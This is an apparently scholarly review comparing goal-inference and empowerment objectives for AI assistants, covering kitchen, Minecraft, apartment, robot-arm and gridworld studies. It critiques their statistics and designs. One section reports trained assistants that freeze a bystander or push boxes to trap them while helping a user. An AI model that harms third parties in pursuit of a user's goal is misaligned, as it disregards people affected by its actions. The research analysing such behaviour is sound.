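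The model fails because it treats each deviation from the best action as an independent slip, whereas people have habits. In Laidlaw and Dragan's example, someone takes a slightly longer route to work four days in a row. The standard model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because the person's goal of reaching the office is already known and the model learns nothing more from the route. Their alternative assigns probabilities to whole policies, so it learns from the first four days that this person takes the longer route. It predicted people's moves in the kitchen nearly as well as a clone trained on many recorded games.

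A more flexible reward model can instead go wrong by treating a habit as something the person wants. Laidlaw and Dragan note that, with enough flexibility, inferring a reward becomes equivalent to imitating the person. Most of the human actions in the recordings were "stay", which does nothing. A reward fitted to them might favour standing still, and an assistant that stands still in Cramped Room gets in the way. This is only a guess, since Myers and colleagues don't describe what the baseline learned or comment on its scores in the kitchen. The very small errors are consistent with this guess, because runs that all ended in the same simple behaviour would have nearly identical scores.

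The table is therefore reasonable evidence that ESR can help a behavior-cloned cook without being told that the goal is to make soup, at least in Cramped Room. It provides little evidence about whether empowerment is better than goal inference. The baseline did worse than random movement in a kitchen where the final goal was obvious, so the difficulty of working out what people want can't explain its failure.

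### What was left to infer

Even with one recipe, the assistant doesn't know which pot the person will use next, which way they will go around the ring or whether they are about to fetch a dish. These are also goals, though they last only a few seconds. A goal-inference assistant could have used the two pots as its goal set and updated its posterior as the person walked. Nobody tested such an assistant against ESR, though it might have helped at the pots in a similar way.

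Laidlaw and Dragan provide some indirect evidence about how much this would help. They trained assistants to maximize the soup score with simulated partners that had different habits. Some assistants could remember the partner's earlier actions and adapt to them, while others saw only the current state. Both groups performed about equally well with the human proxy. Either there was little to gain from learning a partner's habits within one game, or, as Laidlaw and Dragan think possible, assistants with memory were harder to train.

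In these kitchens, knowing how the person behaves seems to have been a larger problem than knowing what they want. Assistants trained with noisily rational partners tended to do poorly with the proxy, even though they were trained on the correct reward. Those trained with partners that had consistent habits did better in all three layouts.

### Kitchens with more than one recipe

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* introduced two layouts with both onions and tomatoes, called Distant Tomato and Many Orders. In these layouts, the assistant has to find out what its partner wants. For example, a person might dislike onions and use only tomatoes. An existing agent added onions to the person's tomatoes anyway, which made a soup that no one had ordered and that earned nothing.

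The study's assistant trained with many simulated partners, each with a hidden reward function that could differ from the game's score. The project page, *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans*, reports that it scored higher than the baselines when paired with cloned, scripted and real partners. People rated it the most helpful. It has no explicit set of goals or posterior over them, so it resembles the lander copilots that learned to infer the landing site implicitly. The study did not include an empowerment assistant.

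These kitchens would be a better place to compare the designs. Suppose the person has put one tomato in an empty pot, leaving two places. Three soups are possible: three tomatoes, two tomatoes and an onion, or one tomato and two onions. If the assistant adds either a tomato or an onion, two soups remain possible. An empowerment assistant that counts possible soups therefore ranks the two ingredients equally and ranks adding nothing above both, because that leaves the person log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits instead of 1.

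A goal-inference assistant would treat the tomato as evidence that the person wants tomato soup. It could add a second tomato and save the person a trip, though it might be adding to a mistake. ESR could fall in between, because it learns from what people do and might give little weight to soups they never make.

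## Goal inference with very many possible goals, 2025 and 2026

One argument for empowerment is that goal inference fails when there are too many possible goals to list, or when the list leaves out the right one. In 2020, an assistant that considered all 24 possible goals failed in half of the trials that started in the centre of the board. Since 2025, several groups have tested goal-inference assistants on tasks with far more possible goals, or with no list of goals.

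### Houses made of blocks

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a simplified version of Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house. The building area has 1,100 cells, each of which holds air or one of nine kinds of block, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

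A house consists of separate blocks, so the assistant doesn't need a list of possible houses. A neural network takes the history of the game as input and estimates how likely each cell of the blueprint is to contain each kind of block. There are only 11,000 of these estimates.

These probabilities are enough to score a move, because each correct placement or removal by either player earns one point and each incorrect one loses a point. If the network gives a stone block in some cell a probability of 80%, placing one there earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. At 40%, the same move would lose 0.2 points on average, so the assistant would do better to wait for more evidence.

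The assistant chooses its actions with Monte Carlo tree search, the method that the program AlphaZero uses to play chess and Go. A chess program knows the rules and can tell who has won. This assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which house they want, so the network predicts both. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Pick an action for the assistant, favouring those that the network recommends or that did well in earlier simulations.
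2. Draw the person's action from the network's predictions, and work out the new state.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the possible blueprints.
4. Repeat until the search reaches a new situation, then use the network's estimate of future reward from there to update the value of every action along the way.

Separating prediction from planning helped the assistant build much more of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that has to learn both from the reward alone. PPO assistants built at most 7% of the house, even with extra incentives to place the right blocks. AssistanceZero, which separates the two, built 27% and reduced the simulated person's building actions from 200 to 158. A version without memory built nothing useful, which suggests that the evidence about the blueprint lay mostly in the sequence of the person's actions.

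The assistants' performance also depended on the human proxy they trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight proxies, two of which tried to earn as much reward as possible. These two predicted real people's actions poorly and built much faster than people do, and the assistants that trained with them did worst. Laidlaw and Dragan had found a similar problem with noisily rational partners in the kitchen task. The best proxy combined tree search with imitation of five real players, recorded over 18 episodes. On its own, it completed 75% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people.

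The table below shows the results with this proxy. The autocomplete assistant predicts the person's next action without seeing the blueprint and acts only when it is confident. The fine-tuned assistant starts from the same model and learns to imitate an expert human helper.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
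| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The AssistanceZero assistant had an advantage because it had trained with the same proxy, but it also helped real people. Sixteen participants each built one house five times, first for practice and then alone and with three different helpers in varying order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. For example, when a person removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed others like them.

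Goal inference can still work with a large goal set if the goals share parts that the assistant can predict separately. Building a house suits this approach especially well because a half-correct guess about the blueprint is still useful. In the 2020 gridworld, by contrast, a guess that was off by one cell could lead the assistant to put a block on top of the goal.

### Keeping several hypotheses open

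Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small language models to propose several possible goals at every step, with a probability for each. Training doesn't require anyone to label the true goals. The reward is

R = Σ qᵢ · log [ P(actions | gᵢ) · P(gᵢ) ] − Σ qᵢ · log qᵢ

where qᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to goal gᵢ. The first sum favours goals that are plausible and explain what the person has done. The second is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is higher when the model spreads them out.

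For any given set of proposed goals, this reward is highest when the probabilities match those given by Bayes' rule. If two goals were equally plausible beforehand and one explains the actions nine times as well as the other, the best probabilities are 90% and 10%. Without the entropy term, it would be best to assign 100% to the more probable goal, even if it was only slightly more probable.

One of the two assistance tasks is Construction, a 10 × 10 gridworld with up to 20 obstacles and eight coloured objects. The person wants to put two particular objects next to each other, and the helper can fetch one of them. There are only 28 possible pairs, so this task tests whether a helper can decide in time, but not whether it can handle a large number of goals. The other task takes place in a simulated apartment, where the person might be setting the table or loading the dishwasher. The goal specifies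 which objects to move, how many of each, and where to put them. With 11 types of object and up to two of each, there would be about 177,000 possible sets for each destination.

Zhang and colleagues measure speedup, which is the time the person takes while the helper stands still, divided by the time they take with its help, minus one. If a task takes 50 steps without help and 40 with it, the speedup is 25%. The Overcooked experiment had no motionless helper for comparison.

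| How the helper gets its hypotheses | Construction | Apartment |
|---|---|---|
| Random goal | 0.0% | −2.2% |
| Small model before training | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| Small model after MindZero training | 23.0% | 19.1% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash kept changing their predictions in Construction, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked anything up. The comparison wasn't quite fair, though, because only the trained model's prompt included the fact that the person always picks up the nearer object first.

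The human proxies were also unusually predictable. In Construction, the proxy follows the shortest path except for a 15% chance of a random action at each step, and the training reward comes from a similar planner. The proxy in the apartment is also a planner. Neither proxy has lasting habits like those that made people hard to predict in the kitchen.

Committing too early to a wrong goal can waste the helper's time or get in the person's way. In Construction, a helper with random goals did no better or worse than one that stood still, so a wrong guess mostly meant a missed chance to help. In the apartment, limiting the trained model to one proposed goal at a time reduced the speedup from 19.1% to 10.3%, and removing the entropy term reduced it to 5.2%. Overconfidence alone can't explain the larger drop, because the single-goal model is always fully committed to its guess and still did better.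 There were only 16 test episodes, though, so the difference between these two results may be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the apartment helper with 12 students on four tasks. The average speedup was 19.7% with the trained model and 2.6% with the untrained one. Gemini-3-Flash reached 23.4%, which was not significantly different from the trained model's result. The untrained model slowed people down on two tasks, by 18.5% on one. The trained model's reported standard error of 6.3 points matches the variation between tasks. With only four tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its speedup runs from about 0% to 40%.

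Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, found that committing early to one goal caused similar problems when people steered a robot arm with a joystick. They compared their method, which keeps several hypotheses, with CASPER, an earlier system that settles on one goal and then carries out the whole task automatically. CASPER often chose the wrong goal, and people had to override it until it found the right one. One participant complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

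### When the goal is not on the list

Fu and colleagues treat shared control as a particle filter, a method that tracks something hidden by keeping a set of weighted guesses (particles) and replacing them over time. Each particle is a possible goal, such as "open the oven". A language model proposes goals from a description of the scene and of what the person has already done. The system queries the model many times in parallel and merges proposals that mean the same thing. It stops when at most 5% of the proposals have come up only once, which suggests that further queries would add little. It then discards those proposals.

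The person's joystick commands update the weights by Bayes' rule. The likelihood of a command depends on how closely its direction matches what the robot would do for that goal:

P(command | goal) ∝ exp[β · (similarity + 1)]

Similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Suppose there are two equally likely goals and β is 1. A command that points directly towards the first goal and at right angles to the second raises the first goal's weight from 50% to 73%, and a second such command raises it to 88%. The robot starts to help once a goal's weight exceeds 80%, and even then its action makes up only 10% of the combined movement.

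The system caps each weight at 95% so that it can recover quickly if the person changes their mind. Without the cap, 20 commands like those in the example would raise the odds to about 485 million to one, and it would take another 20 commands in favour of the other goal to bring them back to even. With the cap, the odds are at most 19 to one, and three commands are enough to reverse them.

The method also addresses the case where the person's goal is not on the robot's list. If the person's commands point away from what the robot would do for every listed goal, the robot stops helping and returns full control to the person. The language model then takes this into account when it proposes new goals. The 2020 goal-inference assistant had no such option.

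Fu and colleagues tested the particle filter with 12 people rather than a simulated proxy. They compared it with CASPER, unaided joystick control, and SAPS, a system that learned from demonstrations and took the person's goal as spoken input. In two scenes where the robot already had suitable skills, the particle filter succeeded more often and took less time than SAPS or CASPER. It was about as fast and successful as unaided control, but people spent less time operating the joystick. Eleven of the 12 people preferred it to the alternatives.

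In a third scene, the robot had no suitable skills, so people had to do the whole task themselves the first time. By the third attempt with the particle filter, every trial succeeded, compared with about 67% for SAPS. Some of that improvement may have come from participants' practice with the scene.

A cooking experiment gives a clearer idea of how much worse robots do when they don't know the set of possible goals. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, simulated a cook who makes one of 30 recipes, and tested robots with and without the list of recipes. The cook followed an error-free script. The researchers ran 967 trials and counted the steps the robot added to recipes that averaged 22.7 steps.

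| What the robot used | Recipes known | Recipes unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 2.12 | 11.75 |
| Actions and stated preferences | 1.92 | 4.90 |
| Actions, preferences and questions | 1.64 | 3.12–4.10 |

Goal inference from actions alone still does badly when the recipes are unknown. The row for actions alone exaggerates the difference, because the robot's usual planning method needs the recipe list, and without it the robot had to use a different method. The second row uses the same method throughout, and the number of extra steps rises from 1.92 with the list to 4.90 without it. Stated preferences, such as "sweet" or "breakfast", therefore help a lot but don't make up for the missing list. The robot that could ask questions asked about two per meal when it didn't know the recipes. The better of the two results in the last cell came from using a larger language model.

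Robots that identified the goal more often did not always help more. With questions and the larger model, the robot without the list identified the correct recipe 79% of the time, against 64% for the robot with the list, but it still added about twice as many steps. Ghose and colleagues relied on language models to judge which actions suited a goal, and those judgments may have been less reliable than the goal inference.

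Proposing goals and then filtering them also works in a simpler setting. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) models how people guess which word someone is spelling with lettered blocks. The model was about as accurate as exact inference over hundreds of words, with a fraction of the computation. It guesses goals but doesn't help anyone reach them.

### The missing comparison with empowerment

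These studies weaken the claim that goal inference fails when goals are numerous or unlisted. But none of them included an empowerment assistant, so they don't show that goal inference works better than empowerment in these tasks.

An assistant that maximises empowerment might have little to do in Minecraft. The person has unlimited blocks and can place or remove any of them, so they can already build any house. A correct block saves them time but barely changes how many different structures they could build with their next 20 actions. An assistant that counted those structures would have almost no reason to prefer a correct block to a wrong one.

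*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) suggests another way to use empowerment in coding assistants. The assistant completes only text that a language model can easily predict, and leaves the important decisions to the person. This resembles the autocomplete assistant in Minecraft, which acted only when it was confident about the person's next move and saved them only 5 of 245 actions. But predictable actions may be rarer in house-building than in code, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't design that baseline to maximise empowerment.

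Any assistant is also limited in how much it can infer. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the information a person's behaviour reveals about their goal can't exceed their empowerment, if the observer sees only the resulting states. Picking out one of 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely houses would take about 1,329 bits. Minecraft offers roughly 20,000 actions at each step, or at most 14.3 bits per action, so the person would need at least 93 actions to show which house they want. The assistant can start helping much sooner because real houses have regular shapes.

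The simulated person in the 2020 trials started out trapped, so their actions could at first reveal nothing about their goal. People in the newer tasks can act freely from the beginning and can undo many of the assistant's mistakes, for example by removing a wrong block in Minecraft or overriding the robot arm. The newer assistants have dealt with many more goals than the 2020 baseline, but under conditions that give them more evidence and make their errors less harmful.

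## Effects on a third person in the same gridworld, 2025 and 2026

In the studies so far, the assistant rarely had to consider anyone but the person it was helping. The main exception was Franzmeyer and colleagues' game of tag, where the assistants had to obstruct pursuers. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander, a person who shares the space but whom the assistant isn't trying to help. One of their examples is a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to meet. They compared an empowerment assistant with one that works towards the user's goal, and measured how each affected the bystander.

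### The grid and the measure of harm

The Disempower-Grid test suite puts a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five board with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander are human proxies that follow routes from A*, a standard path-planning algorithm. Each earns one point for reaching their goal cell, which then reappears somewhere else. Boxes block both the user and the bystander, and only the assistant can move the boxes. An episode lasts 50 steps.

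The assistant has one of four levels of capability. At two of them it has a body, so it takes up a cell and can shift only the boxes next to it. At the third it has no body and can move any box on the board to an adjacent open cell. At the fourth it can also freeze the bystander for three steps.

Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each level. The generator starts the user in a cell with few free neighbours and puts boxes on those neighbours, much like the trapped positions of 2020. It keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the bystander has more to lose than the user when boxes are moved.

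The measure of harm is

D = J(random assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over the episode with later steps discounted slightly. The assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero, however small the loss. The following table gives the share of layouts in which that happened.

| Assistant's capability | Empowerment assistant | Goal-directed assistant | p-value |
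|---|---|---|---|
| With a body, first condition | 43% (34–53) | 49% (39–59) | 0.39 |
| With a body, second condition | 56% (46–65) | 61% (51–70) | 0.47 |
| No body, can move any box | 31% (23–41) | 58% (48–67) | 0.0001 |
| No body, can also freeze the bystander | 27% (19–36) | 96% (90–98) | < 0.0001 |

The brackets show 95% Wilson intervals, and the p-values come from a chi-square test without a continuity correction. Both were calculated here from the percentages. Yang and colleagues also used chi-square tests and found no significant difference between the two objectives when the assistant had a body. Without a body, the goal-directed assistant disempowered the bystander far more often.

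A chi-square test treats the two columns as separate samples, but Yang and colleagues used the same layouts for both objectives, so a paired test would be more sensitive. In the first row, the goal-directed assistant did harm in six more layouts. A paired test would give p = 0.03 if the two assistants differed in only those six layouts, but p = 0.36 if they differed in 30, split 18 to 12. The percentages would be the same in either case, so the first two rows don't establish that the objectives are equally harmful.

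### Why the assistants harm the bystander

Yang and colleagues trace the harm to "local tradeoff actions", which raise the user's present and future empowerment and lower the bystander's. They prove that the bystander loses empowerment overall if the assistant picks such actions often enough. Suppose that over an episode it picks them four more times than a random assistant would, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. The total loss is at least 0.8 bits, so the bystander ends up worse off if the gains from all other actions come to no more than 0.5 bits. The theorem mostly adds up gains and losses, and a designer can't use it to predict which objective will lead an assistant to choose tradeoff actions.

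Such actions are easiest to find at bottlenecks. In one hand-made layout, the user is trapped near a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time. The assistant frees the user by pushing a box to the right, which traps the bystander. Stepping aside without pushing the box would have helped the user just as much. The assistant never pulls the box back, because doing so would not benefit the user.

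Yang and colleagues suggest that freezing explains the 96%. An assistant rewarded for getting the user to the goal can benefit from freezing a bystander, who then can't walk into the user's path or enter a hallway first. An empowerment assistant has less to gain because its reward depends on where the user could be three steps from now, which a bystander on the other side of the board hardly affects. Freezing a bystander in a doorway would even lower the user's empowerment.

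The empowerment assistant does worse in other cases, where it stops on the bystander's goal and stays there. Neither assistant has information about that goal, but the goal-directed one tends to keep moving because the user's goal reappears in a new place after every success. The empowerment assistant can reach a position from which no move would raise the user's score, and that position may be the cell the bystander needs.

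Parking also exposes a weakness in the measure. On an empty five-by-five board, a person in the centre can reach 21 cells in three moves. If one of those cells becomes unavailable, their empowerment falls only from 4.39 to 4.32 bits, even if that cell is their goal and they score nothing for the rest of the episode.

### What the percentages leave out

A rate near 50% is hard to interpret because any loss counts, however small. If an assistant affected the bystander no differently, on average, from a random one, noise in training and measurement would produce a small loss in about half of the layouts and a small gain in the other half. Four of the eight rates in the table are compatible with 50%, and a fifth, 61%, is only just incompatible with it. These rates might reflect serious harm in some layouts and real benefits in others, or little effect in either direction. The average size of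 the loss would distinguish between these possibilities.

The 96% and the two low rates for the empowerment assistant without a body are the clearer results. That assistant left the bystander with at least as much empowerment as random moves did in about 70% of those layouts.

However, the random assistant is not a neutral baseline, because it pushes boxes onto the bystander's clear path and, in the fourth condition, sometimes freezes the bystander. With three boxes that can each move in four directions, plus freezing and doing nothing, it would have 14 actions. If it chose among them with equal probability and each freeze lasted three steps, the bystander would be frozen about 20% of the time. An assistant that never used the freeze would look helpful by comparison. The fall from 31% to 27% therefore doesn't show that a more capable empowerment assistant is safer, although Yang and colleagues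 suggest that, with the right objective, greater capability can go along with less harm. The goal-directed assistant's 96% is also worse than it looks, because it did worse than a random assistant that was already freezing the bystander.

The way Yang and colleagues estimate empowerment matters too. Formally, they use effective empowerment over a person's next three actions. Their algorithm does something simpler:

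1. Pick one first action for the person, while everyone else moves at random.
2. Let everybody, including the assistant, move at random for the remaining two steps.
3. Record where the person ends up, and repeat many times for each first action.
4. Calculate how much the first action reveals about the final position.

The estimate measures only the first action's influence, and the two random steps that follow make its effect harder to detect. On a large open grid where a person can step in four directions or stay put, the first action gives about 0.71 bits of information about their position three steps later, while three-step empowerment is log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits. The estimate also differs from effective empowerment as Myers and colleagues used it, because the A* routes affect which states the person visits but not their estimated control in each one.

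A frozen bystander's first action has no effect, so their score is zero until the freeze ends. An assistant that froze the bystander again every three steps would bring their total close to zero. This fairly reflects being frozen, but the score drops far more than it does when the assistant stays on a goal, which can lose the bystander just as many points.

The estimate covers only three steps ahead, so a box that blocks a room's only exit doesn't lower the score of a bystander four steps away until they come closer. It would probably still detect most such cases in time, because the board is small and the bystander is usually heading somewhere, but it would miss more on a larger map.

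The harm measure may favour the empowerment assistant, because it uses the same quantity that assistant maximises. Moving boxes into corners gives everyone more room, so an assistant that improves the user's mobility will often improve the bystander's too. The goal-directed assistant has no reason to create room the user doesn't need. It might still leave the bystander's route open, in which case the bystander would have fewer options without losing any points. Comparing how many goals the bystander reaches with each assistant would favour neither.

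A harm rate can also favor an assistant that does very little, because an idle assistant disempowers nobody. The bystander's loss therefore needs to be compared with the user's gain.

### Whether the goal-directed assistant infers anything

Yang and colleagues describe the goal-directed assistant in the main text as inferring the user's goal, but in the appendix they write that its observations include the goal when it is maximising the user's chance of reaching it. If the appendix is right, the assistant has no goal to infer, and the second column of the table describes an oracle that already knows what the user wants.

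Freezing the bystander helps whichever cell the user is heading for, so an assistant unsure of the goal would have much the same incentive to do it as one that knew it. A real goal-inference assistant might therefore also have a rate well above 50% in the fourth condition.

The 58% for moving boxes is less likely to carry over. An oracle needs to clear only one route and can leave the box anywhere else. An assistant that considers several goals likely would do better to keep several routes open, and the bystander might use some of them. But it could also make mistakes that an oracle never makes, such as blocking a hallway while clearing a route to a goal the user doesn't have. Because the user begins boxed in, these mistakes could happen early and last a long time. Nobody has run this version, and the result could be higher or lower than 58%.

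The table compares an assistant that ignores the user's goal with one that probably knows it. If it does, knowing the goal does nothing to protect the bystander, and seems to leave the bystander worse off when a freeze button is available.

### An earlier version blamed empowerment

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) drew a different lesson in the first version of the paper, posted in November as *When Empowerment Disempowers*. They warned in the abstract that goal-agnostic objectives which "seem aligned in single-agent settings can become misaligned in multi-agent contexts". In that version, they tested four objectives that did not use the user's goal, including empowerment and choice, and all four disempowered the bystander in each of four hand-designed examples.

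They wrote that these results challenged the assumption that goal-agnostic objectives are inherently safer than goal-directed ones. But the experiments had no goal-directed assistant, so the results could show only that empowerment can do harm. When a goal-directed assistant is added, empowerment does better in the two conditions where the difference is clear. The new title no longer names empowerment as the cause.

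The freezing results changed most. In the first version, an empowerment assistant learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on. In the current one, the empowerment assistant with a freeze button has the lowest rate of disempowerment in the table. Several things changed between the two, so it's hard to say which of them mattered:

- Generated layouts replaced a single hand-designed example.
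- The user and bystander had learned their behaviour through reinforcement learning, and now follow A* routes.
- A freeze lasted four steps instead of three.

The longer freeze could have mattered if the empowerment estimate already covered the next three steps, because a newly frozen bystander would then have stayed still throughout the period that counted towards the user's score. The layout is a more likely reason. The designers built the examples around a narrow hallway to show disempowerment clearly, and a moving bystander gets in the user's way more often there than on an average board.

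### Giving the bystander a share of the objective

An obvious remedy is joint empowerment, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Van der Heiden and colleagues proposed it in 2020 for coordination between agents. Yang and colleagues tested it on 110 versions of one hallway map, which had the same walls, boxes and starting positions but different locations for the key and goal. A person had to pick up the key before entering the goal. The ordinary empowerment assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 versions. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box.

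Joint empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Compared with ordinary empowerment, it raised the bystander's reward and lowered the user's (both p < 0.001). In the original layout, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

The appendix to the first version counts 51 layouts (48%) in which the bystander's empowerment rose and 55 (52%) in which it didn't, so it rose in about half. The average gain in the first group was 2.08% over the random baseline, and the average loss in the second was 0.59%. Over all 106 layouts, the average was a gain of between 0.7% and 0.8%. Sorting the layouts by outcome before testing them makes the reported significance of the first group's gain hard to interpret, because a group chosen for a rise in the bystander's empowerment will show one.

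Joint empowerment therefore mostly brought the bystander back to where a random assistant would have left them, and it left the user worse off. Yang and colleagues didn't test it on the layouts in the table, so the trial doesn't show how it would affect freezing. They also note that it would be difficult to use with many bystanders, because the assistant has to know what actions are available to each of them.

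Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner described this remedy more cautiously over time. In a 2025 conference abstract about caregiving, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, they wrote that multi-agent versions of empowerment let an assistant "empower one person without harming another". By November they were reporting a drawback for the user. In the current version, the experiment is in an appendix, where they add that an assistant that accepts this drawback might be better aligned with society's values, depending on whose interests it ought to serve.

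Another drawback of a plain sum is that it allows any loss to the bystander if the user gains more. Suppose each has 2 bits of empowerment, and moving a box would raise the user's to 4 and lower the bystander's to 1. The sum rises from 4 to 5, so a joint-empowerment assistant moves the box.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a formula that would reject this trade:

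P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I)

I is one person's power, the sum runs over everyone present, and ξ sets how strongly the formula protects the least powerful. This measure of power is based on how reliably a person can attain each of many possible goals, so someone who can bring about any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits. With ξ = 1, moving the box lowers P from 1 to 0.83, and no gain to the user could justify the move, because P stays below 1 as long as the bystander has only 1 bit. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), recommends a ξ of at least 1 to protect a person's "last" bit of power.

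The formula would still let the assistant free a trapped user. If clearing a path changes the user's power from 0 bits to 2 and the bystander's from 4 to 3, P rises from −0.09 to 1.42. But the formula gives the user no priority. Swapping the two people's power leaves P unchanged, so an assistant that maximised it would work for whoever had the least power at the time, including a bystander who never asked for help. Heitzig and Potham leave empirical tests of the formula to a companion paper.

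## Ways of combining goal inference and empowerment

Hybrid assistants aim to avoid the mistakes of goal inference without the wasted effort of empowerment, and their designs differ mainly in where they combine the two methods. One design adds empowerment to the assistant's reward. Another plans for all the likely goals at once, which already favours actions that are useful for several of them. A third uses a rule to switch the assistant to empowerment whenever the goal is unclear. Researchers have tested the first two, but the third seems to be only a suggestion so far.

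### Adding empowerment to the reward

The lander copilot with the empowerment bonus is a tested hybrid of this kind, since its reward also included landing at the right site. Du and colleagues' general formula, however, uses the original reward only for matters unrelated to the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. An assistant built that way would use no information about the goal.

A version with an explicit goal posterior could score each action a as

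Score(a) = Σ P(g) · saved(a, g) + c · ΔE(a)

where saved(a, g) is the number of steps the action saves if the goal is g, ΔE(a) is the change in the person's empowerment, and c says how many steps a bit of empowerment is worth. The weakness of this formula is that c stays the same throughout the task. Extra options are worth more at the start, when the person could want anything, than at the end, when they are one step from a goal that the assistant has correctly identified. A c that suits the start may keep the assistant widening options at the end, much as the lander hovered when its bonus was too large.

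### Planning for several goals at once

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, developed a robot arm that helps before it knows which object a person is reaching for. Most earlier systems predicted one goal and then assisted with that goal, so they gave little help until the prediction was confident. Javdani and colleagues instead choose the action with the lowest expected cost over the whole posterior:

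Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) · Q_g(x, a, u)

Here b(g) is the probability of goal g, x is the robot's position, u is the person's joystick input and a is the robot's action. Q_g is the total cost of reaching g if the robot takes action a now and acts optimally for g afterwards.

Hindsight optimization is named for its simplifying assumption that the true goal will be revealed at the next step. It finds the best policy for each goal separately and averages their costs. This average can underestimate the real cost but never overestimate it. An exact solution would find the single policy with the lowest average cost, given that the assistant will stay uncertain for a while, but this is intractable for a robot arm that moves continuously.

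For example, suppose two objects are ahead of the robot's hand, one to the left and one to the right. Moving forward brings the hand one step closer to both. Moving left brings it one step closer to the left object but one step further from the right one. If the two objects are equally likely to be the goal, moving forward saves one step on average and moving left saves none, so the robot moves forward. Once the hand is directly between the objects, no movement brings it closer to both. Moving left then saves 2p − 1 steps on average, where p is the probability that the left object is the goal, so how much the robot can help depends on how confident it is about the goal.

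The robot repeats the following steps 50 times a second:

1. Update the posterior by Bayes' rule, using only the person's inputs.
2. Calculate the cost of reaching each goal. If there are several ways to grasp an object, use the cheapest.
3. Average these costs over the posterior, and move in the direction that lowers the average fastest.

Inferring the goal only from the person's inputs prevents a feedback loop. If the robot's own movement towards an object counted as evidence that the person wanted it, the posterior probability of a wrong guess would rise every time the robot acted on that guess.

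### Results with robot arms

The 2015 study compared hindsight optimization with a method that predicts a goal and then blends its own movement with the person's. Ten people used each method to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with hindsight optimization (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021). Both methods used the same goal predictor, so the difference came from how they used the prediction.

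But the participants felt more in control with blending and tended to prefer it. On a scale from 1 (strong preference for blending) to 7 (strong preference for hindsight optimization), the average was 2.9, although this was not significantly different from neutral. One person said of hindsight optimization, the faster method, that they didn't like "feeling it has a mind of its own".

In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) added a harder task, in which people used a robot arm to spear one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so people had to press a button to switch to the others. The most tedious part, turning the fork to point downwards, came first and was the same for every bite.

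Blending did badly here because it gave no help 69% of the time. It took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to help, whereas people using hindsight optimization finished the whole movement in 18.5 seconds on average. With hindsight optimization, the robot turned the fork and moved it towards all the bites while it was still uncertain. People succeeded more often with hindsight optimization than with blending (p = 0.0498) and this time ranked it higher (p = 0.006). The study analysed 22 people, and eight of them never needed to switch modes.

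The method also had a fault that a better posterior would not fix. If the camera's estimate of a bite's position was slightly off, the robot kept pulling the fork back to that position while the person tried to correct it.

In a third study, a robot stamped boxes while a person tied ribbons around them, and each had to avoid the box the other was using. The robot never collided with the person when it used hindsight optimization, but was in collision 0.44% of the time when it predicted a goal and then committed to an action. However, the task took 65.9 seconds with hindsight optimization and 60.6 with the committed robot. Javdani and colleagues attribute the difference to slower robot movements, because the committed robot could use a more optimised motion planner, so it is not clear that planning for several goals itself slowed the task.

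Later assistants also consider several possible goals. The assistant in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) averages costs over sampled pairs of a goal and a policy for pursuing it. The household helper in *NOPA* (2023) keeps several proposed goals and estimates how uncertain it is about them, instead of predicting only the most probable one.

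*Shared Autonomy with IDA* uses a more cautious rule for the lunar lander. The copilot takes over only if its action is better than the pilot's for every possible landing site. If its action is better for eight of nine sites, the pilot keeps control, even though an expected-cost planner might well intervene. The rule gives all sites equal weight and needs no posterior.

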